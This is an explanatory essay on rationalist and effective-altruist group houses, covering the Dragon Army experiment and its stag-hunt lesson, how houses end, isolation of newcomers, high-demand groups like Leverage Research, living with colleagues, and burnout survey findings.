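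Even a sympathetic reviewer doubted the plan's priorities. He argued that people improve because they need a skill for some real task, but the plan's second stage gave projects only three of the 13 scheduled hours a week. He estimated a 20% chance of success, a 30% chance of an instructive failure, a 25% chance of the house gradually becoming a normal one, and a 25% chance of some kind of disaster, most likely ordinary house drama.

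### What the residents tried

About 20 people came to a trial weekend for Dragon Army, and roughly half of them joined. For the first six weeks, residents got up and exercised together three times a week, and nobody missed a session except because of illness or travel. But the early mornings were hard on some, and the exercise did not quite meet the fitness goals of about half the house. Duncan (2018) writes in *Dragon Army Retrospective* that the house declared the experiment a success and moved on to others, which he later considered a mistake.

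On Tuesdays, one to three residents used money from the house fund to cook for everybody. After dinner, the whole house did a different activity each week, such as planning or one-to-one conversations. Anyone who broke a rule did push-ups and donated $5, which was supposed to settle the matter and prevent lingering resentment. Duncan decided this penalty was far too weak, but the only harsher one available seemed to be expulsion.

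About halfway through, they began an "effort exchange", in which two residents spent about half an hour doing whatever a third wanted, rotating until each had had a turn. They mostly used it for housework. Duncan thought it was the practice most worth keeping.

Much of the rest never got going. The residents started three overlapping three-week experiments and then dropped the format. Weekly check-ins with the commander began only after several months, and he never made sure people put in their 20 hours. When a resident asked him late in the experiment whether the house actually had standards, he answered, "No, and it's my fault."

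Duncan gave the house a B- compared with an ordinary rationalist house and a D- compared with its charter. He gave himself a D. His grades for the ten other residents ranged from D- to B+ and averaged C+.

One of those residents similarly thought the house was perhaps 10 to 30% better than the one the same people would have formed without a clear structure, but basically a failure at its stated goals. Both people had put six months into the house and were comparing it with one that never existed. Their judgements are still more believable than most praise of group houses, because both also called the project a failure by its own standard. The disasters some critics had predicted did not happen, though one of those critics replied that this didn't prove there had been no risk.

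### Why it fell short

Duncan's list of lessons has more than 17 items, and the most practical ones are about doing less. He would have chosen about four regular commitments, such as exercise, a shared evening and study, and kept them for the whole six months. He would have started some of them straight after the trial weekend, so that people who disliked the arrangement could drop out before moving in. He also wanted a weekly day off from all house duties, because he had felt on call for other people's problems throughout. He would have set the house fund at 25% of rent instead of 10%.

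Duncan also thought he should have given more orders. A commenter with no connection to the house doubted that he could have enforced them. The commenter argued that a drill sergeant loses very little by throwing out a recruit, but Duncan's housemates paid rent and shared a lease, so if one of them refused to do push-ups, he could only ask them to leave. A resident replied that this was roughly right, though some people were not on the lease and everyone would probably have deferred to Duncan about removing someone. The commenter suggested that a commander who wanted real authority would have to let people live there free, which would be extremely expensive.

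The resident and Duncan both thought an easier way out would have helped. Duncan had resisted this because he wanted people to commit fully. He later wished he had arranged for anyone unhappy after three or four months to move to Event Horizon, since he could then have asked more of those who stayed. Some critics had asked for an exit beforehand, and he conceded that they were right, though he disagreed with their reasons.

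The person who had been absent most often gave a different explanation. Activities for the whole house had to suit everybody, so they rarely covered the skills any one person most wanted to improve. Group exercise felt like a burden and did this resident little good. They also had depression and other commitments, and thought the depression alone might have been enough to keep them away. They argued that a house can reasonably ask for a lot of time if its members share one major project, but should offer help and require little if their goals differ.

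The residents also disagreed about rituals. Duncan had become more convinced that hand gestures, jargon and set phrases could determine whether such a house succeeded or failed, and that he had used too few of them. The resident who gave the 10 to 30% estimate saw no evidence for this. They counted about three obviously important things that had not happened, along with about six of uncertain importance, and thought a single failed house could not show whether the rituals mattered. They suggested the simpler change of putting everyone's desks in a shared room. Their own computer was in their bedroom, so they usually spent the whole day there.

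### The stag hunt

Duncan put the stag hunt ahead of his other lessons. In game theory, this is a situation in which people gain most if they all join a difficult effort, but each does better with a safer option if the others might not join. In his version, ten hunters each choose a stag or a rabbit. Hunting the stag takes 5 units from each person and brings in 100, or 10 each, but only if all ten take part. Hunting a rabbit takes 1 unit and brings in 3.

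| What the ten hunters do | Total cost | Total catch | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunt the stag | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Nine hunt the stag, one hunts a rabbit | 46 | 3 | −43 |
| All hunt rabbits | 10 | 30 | +20 |

A single defection therefore leaves the group 93 units worse off. In Duncan's version the hunters share everything they catch, but the choice is easier to analyse if each rabbit hunter keeps their own rabbit and so is sure of a net 2. Let *q* be the chance that all nine others hunt the stag. A hunter who also chooses the stag can expect a net 10*q* − 5, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.7.

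If the nine decide independently and each holds with probability *r*, the chance that all of them hold is *r*⁹. For that to exceed 70%, *r* has to be above about 96%.

| Reliability of each of the nine | Chance that all nine hold | Expected net gain from hunting the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | −1.1 |
| 95% | 63% | +1.3 |
| 96.1% | 70% | +2.0 |
| 99% | 91% | +4.1 |

Before the house opened, Duncan had written that he couldn't rely on a colleague who was only 95% reliable. By these numbers, he was narrowly right. Smaller groups require less reliability. Four people with the same individual gains and losses would each need to be only about 89% reliable. This fits Duncan's report that at CFAR workshops, groups of four almost always committed fully to helping one another after three days. At the house, he had tried to get the same commitment from nearly three times as many people while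 they went about their ordinary lives.

A commenter objected that housework seldom has this structure. If one person cleans the sink, it's cleaner for everyone even if nobody else helps, so the effort isn't wasted. The usual problem is that the others can enjoy the clean sink without helping, which a cleaner or a rota solves.

Events are a better match. A resident gave the example of cancelling something important to arrive on time for a house event, then finding others late or missing. Optional events at Dragon Army drew about two people on average, which made people less willing to host them.

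But the group exercise had almost perfect attendance for six weeks, and the house still gave it up because half the residents didn't get enough out of it. In Duncan's terms, the stag was not worth 10 to each of them. The absent resident made the same complaint about the house as a whole, and more orders or rituals would not have resolved it.

### How houses end

Dragon Army had a fixed end date. Duncan was tired and thought he might not lead a second stage. But the resident who gave the 10 to 30% estimate expected to stay on, and thought the house would probably become a regular rationalist house with somewhat more structure.

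People disagree about how often other houses end badly. In an online discussion about buying homes together, one person remembered several stories of bad endings and guessed that half of rationalist houses break up because of conflict. They admitted that people are more likely to tell stories about the failures, but said they would assume 50% until somebody did proper research.

Someone who knew many Bay Area houses strongly disagreed. They could think of perhaps one public story of a house that ended badly, and that house wasn't typical. They knew of plenty that had closed amicably because young single people's lives keep changing. When there was conflict, often one person moved out and the house continued. Many houses closed around the start of the pandemic, often because residents disagreed about how to respond to it, but this person didn't necessarily count those disagreements as conflict.

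A third participant believed that most group houses of any kind end through conflict, and had heard as many such stories from outside the rationalist community as from inside. None of them had counted how houses ended. The first person's stories overrepresent dramatic failures, while someone with many friends in group houses may not hear about quieter quarrels. Part of the disagreement is also over what counts as conflict. If four housemates split up because two want to see their partners during a pandemic and two fear infection, one observer could reasonably call it conflict and another a difference in circumstances.

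Some houses end for reasons that have little to do with the residents' relationships, as Citadel did when its landlord and the housing authorities became involved. Residents don't always have to leave when they start families. In 2017, a commenter who was about to move into a Bay Area group house knew of three group houses with children, where other adults in the house helped with childcare.

The person who guessed 50% took it as a reason to rent, because a falling-out between housemates who own a home together is something like a divorce with more people. That person suggested buying only after living together for a year, with a contract that sets out what happens to the share of anyone who leaves. Another participant proposed that the house keep a fund, or take out a joint loan, to buy out the person leaving. Having one resident own the house and rent rooms to the others would also be simpler,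 but the owner would bear the loss if the tenants didn't pay.

In Manchester, an organiser who owned a group house said that residents had left unannounced, owing about £3,000. He called this a violation of "this most basic of social norms" and concluded that the city's rationalist community was doomed. Someone replied that the amounts were disputed.

The organiser answered that the debts had built up over months and that, with one exception, he had heard of no general dispute until after the residents had gone. The exception was a resident who had given him information that helped him get £1,800 off the price of the house, and who later claimed part of the saving against the rent. The organiser thought a friend would have shared the information for free, but said he might have paid about £100 if the resident had asked at the time. Settling accounts at a monthly meeting, as the London advisers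 recommended, would probably have revealed the disagreement while everyone still lived there.

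## Do the houses isolate people, blur work and home, or wear them out?

Even a house that works well for its residents can isolate people who don't live there. In Berkeley, rationalists and effective altruists did much of their socialising in private homes, and hosts tended to invite people they already knew and trusted. Newcomers who had no friends in the community had few other places to meet people.

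### Getting invited

An organiser who had lived in rationalist houses in Berkeley since 2015 wrote in 2018 that people moving to the area would ask how to get involved, and that most of the interesting conversations took place at private events. The organiser couldn't invite strangers to other people's homes, but offered to meet them first and vouch for them later. Few accepted, and most never wrote again.

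In March 2018 the organiser rented the ground floor beneath Event Horizon and opened it as the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. People could work there during the day or come to events, and visitors could stay in one of two guest rooms. *Humans need places*, an essay supporting the project, argued that if EA or rationality were a religion, it would already have a church or temple.

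By June, REACH was holding three to six events a week. Its guest rooms had gone from about a quarter full in March to at least three-quarters full in May. But someone has to pay for a public room and look after it, whereas residents who host a dinner at home do that unpaid. The rent was $4,500 a month, and the landlord raised it to $6,000 within about three months. Two funders turned the project down. Crowdfunding and guests' payments barely covered the original rent, and the organiser took a part-time job to pay personal bills.

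A critic doubted that REACH was the best solution. Most established members already had as many friends as they could keep up with, so they had little reason to meet newcomers. The critic suggested giving money to group houses that hosted short-term guests. Even at REACH, some regulars didn't know whether they should talk to the people staying overnight.

People who did get invited could be lonely too. *Project Hufflepuff*, an appeal for rationalists to value supportive work more highly, reported that many rationalists felt lonely even in the tight Berkeley cluster, and REACH's organiser admitted to feeling lonely too. The houses may not have caused this. An organiser in San Francisco's wider group house scene told Ruiz and You that people had often been lonely before they came to the city and had found it hard to make friends.

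Newcomers were still struggling in 2022, when effective altruists encouraged people to spend the summer in the Bay Area. Two organisers later surveyed the visitors and found that some had expected an obvious community but couldn't find it. This was hardest for people without a room in a group house, a desk in a shared office or a job at an EA organisation. Many visitors described two social tiers, separated by access to the offices or a job at an EA organisation, so opening up the houses would have removed only some of the barriers.

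In an online discussion the next year, one person argued that the houses also affect careers, because some opportunities come from living in them and people who can't or don't want to live there lose out. The examples included a woman put off by the prospect of sharing with nine men, people whose religion rules out mixed housing, and people who find a crowded home overwhelming. Someone replied that the barrier exists even without the houses, and that a house lowers it for those who move in. At worst, they said, residents become slightly harder for others to meet because they have less need to go out.

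Both effects can occur, and the balance depends on whom the residents let in. Citadel held public meetings at home, so people could benefit from it without living there. A house that holds only private dinners mainly helps its residents and their friends.

### Benton House and Leverage Research

Residents can also become isolated. In August 2025 Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, published an article in Asterisk based on interviews with ten people from groups in or near the community, and with others who knew the community's early history. Many of the groups were high-demand, meaning that they ask for a large share of their members' time, loyalty and private life.

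Brennan counts Benton House, whose founders wanted to recruit talented young rationalists, as a high-demand group that turned out basically functional. People from Benton House and similar groups remembered fairly ordinary days. One learned to drive and found a first programming job. Another once scrambled about 30 eggs in a wok, wrote posts for LessWrong and helped someone immigrate.

Leverage Research also housed its employees together, which seemed a sensible way to save money. It arranged their meals and transport, handled their mail and provided their therapy. They mostly made friends and dated within the group. Many lost touch with people outside, and some found themselves helpless after they left.

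Other rationalists made this worse without meaning to. At parties, people from Leverage had to defend or apologise for their employer while others made small talk, so they went to fewer parties. The research groups inside Leverage also kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest.

Residents of both places lived together and believed their work was extremely important, so neither fact can explain the difference. Brennan argues that groups do better when their members spend their time on things with an outside test, such as learning to program or writing for publication, and worse when they spend many hours discussing each other's psychology. Within Leverage, too, groups with practical goals, such as one that launched a cryptocurrency, tended to be more functional.

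Brennan advises readers to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be cautious about joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go. Someone who gets work, housing and therapy from one group can lose all three by quarrelling with it, so they have a strong reason not to. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that two members of the same group can have very different experiences, partly because one feels secure enough to object or leave and the other doesn't. One interviewee suggested a simpler test of whether a project is a cult: whether "you leave both the office and the house regularly".

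Most of the houses described so far pass part of this test easily, because they are not their residents' employer.

Brennan's interviews are good evidence of how a group can go wrong, but not of how often ordinary houses do. Brennan drew the sample largely from groups known for their troubles and didn't compare them with a random set of group houses, or with people the same age who lived alone. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients, which probably made them more candid but no more representative. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional", and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about.

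### Living with colleagues

*EA Culture and Causes* describes a milder kind of dependence. When someone's friends, colleagues and partners all belong to one movement, trouble at work can threaten the rest of their life, so they become more anxious about failing. They also have a reason not to question the movement's ideas. The essay relies mostly on general reasoning, but *In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA* (Amber Dawn, 2023) reports something similar from experience. Amber Dawn, a London freelancer with mostly EA clients, many EA friends and two EA partners, felt "locked in" for a while, which made it hard to think clearly about the movement's positions. It helped to realise that most of these friends would stay friends after a change of mind.

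One effective altruist, who had lived with managers, direct reports and other colleagues in the course of ten years, wrote a guide to doing it well. The writer had got a great deal out of living with colleagues, but warned that it raises the stakes of both the working relationship and the one at home, most of all when one housemate manages another.

A manager who lives with an employee may favour them, or appear to, and may put off dealing with their poor work because dismissing a housemate would be so painful. If the manager works in the living room on a Sunday morning, the employee may feel pressure to work too, but complaining would mean criticising the boss. The guide therefore makes the manager responsible for setting rules that the employee is happy with.

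Colleagues who live elsewhere can be at a disadvantage too. Housemates may discuss projects at home or pass responsibilities to each other without noticing, and someone new to the team then has to join people who already spend their evenings together.

The guide's main remedy is to agree before moving in on when and where people may talk about work. The writer usually started with strict rules, such as allowing work talk in only one room, and relaxed them later, since loosening a rule is less awkward than tightening one. The guide also recommends that a junior housemate have a mentor on another team, at about the manager's level, who can notice if things become strained, and that moving out be a normal option. The writer and one colleague stopped living together after a few months, partly because they had different standards of tidiness and wanted more distance from work, and their relationship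 recovered.

The same problem can arise with hiring and grants. A funder who rejects a housemate's application still has to live with them, and the rejection could leave the household short of rent. In a discussion of Amber Dawn's post, someone asked whether effective altruists hire their friends more than other people do, or whether friendly colleagues just move in together, but nobody in the discussion had data.

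### Would it be better to keep them apart?

Amber Dawn accepts that overlapping work and personal lives lead to conflicts of interest and disadvantage people outside the social scene, but thinks the benefits are greater. Friends trust each other and work harder for each other, and companies pay for team-building exercises to get the same result. Amber Dawn also objects to measures milder than a ban, arguing that a norm against living with or befriending colleagues would either prevent some good friendships or be pointless because it didn't work.

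Jeff Kaufman replied that some roles rule out some relationships. For example, a charity can tell staff who deal with donors not to date major donors, and a staff member can give up the role if the relationship matters more. Jack Lewars thought Amber Dawn was arguing against a position nobody held. He wanted organisations to let people form whatever relationships they liked, as long as they disclosed the relationships and took no part in decisions about each other's pay or promotion.

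These rules are harder to apply in small organisations. Lewars gave the example of a team of five whose chief executive is dating an employee. Someone else can take over as the employee's manager, but that person still answers to the chief executive. Much the same problem would arise if the chief executive and the employee were housemates, so in a very small organisation someone may have to give up either the job or the living arrangement.

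In another discussion, someone argued against a universal ban on effective altruists living together. The person guessed that a ban would cost them many thousands of dollars a month in extra rent and office space, make them lonelier, and waste their time on commuting.

The rent estimate is plausible if the alternative is living alone. Ten people in Berkeley would together pay about $7,450 a month more to live alone than to share two-bedroom flats. But they could also share with people from outside the movement, as another participant did in an expensive city. The reply was that discouraging people from living together makes it harder for them to find any shared home. This is a fair objection to banning all EA houses, but a much weaker objection to a rule that people shouldn't live with their managers.

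Several proposals in the discussion dealt with dependence more directly. One was for employees to rent from an ordinary landlord instead of someone they work with. Another was to let anyone in free housing from an employer stay for three months after leaving the job. One participant considered it a duty to make sure people can quit and still have somewhere to live, whatever the savings. Another participant said that living with the boss and using the house as an office would be "my own personal hell", and that they would refuse any job that required it. An employer who combines home and office in this way may therefore lose good applicants.

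Some houses for start-up founders deliberately combine work and home so that residents can think about little besides work. Thomas Schulz, who founded Solaris for this purpose, told Ruiz and You that at 27 he no longer had much interest in large group houses and had moved to a more ordinary flatshare.

### Burnout

Mike Blume arrived at Benton House depressed, lonely and unemployed. Living there greatly improved his mood and helped him get things done. When he woke up tired, he told Brennan, he would remind himself that "the lightcone", rationalist jargon for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. Looking back, he thought nobody could keep up that sense of responsibility forever: "You burn out on it eventually." He became a programmer and gives to charities working on AI safety and global health.

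Julia Wise, who works on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, also treats burnout and housing as separate matters. In *Advice to a new EA org employee* (2022), she told a friend joining an organisation focused on existential risk that it was "not trying to guard you against burnout", so the friend would have to decide how much protection to arrange. She separately advised that people who have had bitter breakups or clashes with housemates should probably keep work apart from housing, dating and friendship. She added that roles can change, so someone who is only a housemate now could be in the same chain of management within a year.

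A house could still make burnout more likely by making it harder to stop thinking about work. A participant in a summer residency at Constellation, a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, gives an example in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (August 2026). One resident of the programme was planning a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in Berkeley their colleagues discussed AI safety over lunch and their housemates also worked on AI.

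The essay mentions other possible causes, including poor management and youth, and the writer said other high-pressure fields might produce the same patterns. A senior programme manager thought people burned out even without very long hours, because those who believe they are reducing the risk of human extinction find it hard to justify resting. The writer also benefited from being surrounded by people who understood the work.

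The 2022 summer visitors were mostly positive about their stay. When asked whether they would recommend a summer in the Bay Area to someone in a similar situation, they gave an average score of nearly 8 out of 10. Only about five of 53 thought their own visit had not been worthwhile, for reasons that included harm to their mental health and the loss of their usual support. The organisers wrote that last-minute work on housing and guides had heavily burdened some of the people helping. Duncan also felt on call for others throughout his time running Dragon Army. The people who keep a house or a community going may be at more risk than the people who enjoy it.

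Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, interviewed Greenberg about a survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. According to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder. Greenberg didn't report results by living arrangement.

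In a discussion of these figures, one person compared them with surveys of early-career academics, in which about half had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. Someone replied that academics suffer from bad pay and a shortage of jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The first person answered that many people in AI safety move between fellowships that last only a few months and have to keep applying for new ones. If so, insecure work could explain some of the strain, even among people who live alone and rarely think about extinction.

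The most representative survey of effective altruists had more positive results. In *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss), 36.8% of respondents thought their experiences with EA had improved their mental health, 36.0% saw no change and 16.4% thought their mental health had got worse. More engaged people were more likely to report a change in either direction. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025) describes a further analysis of the same survey, which found no significant overall difference by engagement. Deeper involvement may therefore help some people and harm others, with the effects roughly cancelling out on average.

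Wise and colleagues warn that people who left EA after bad experiences are less likely to have answered, and that nobody has compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. A commenter added that people tend to overestimate how much their own choices benefit them, as smokers may with smoking. Residents who praise their house could be making the same mistake.

Nobody has published a burnout rate for residents of these houses. A useful survey would have to compare people with similar jobs and beliefs about AI who live with colleagues, with other friends or alone. Researchers would also have to survey them before they moved in, because people who already find it hard to stop working may be especially keen to live with others who do the same work.
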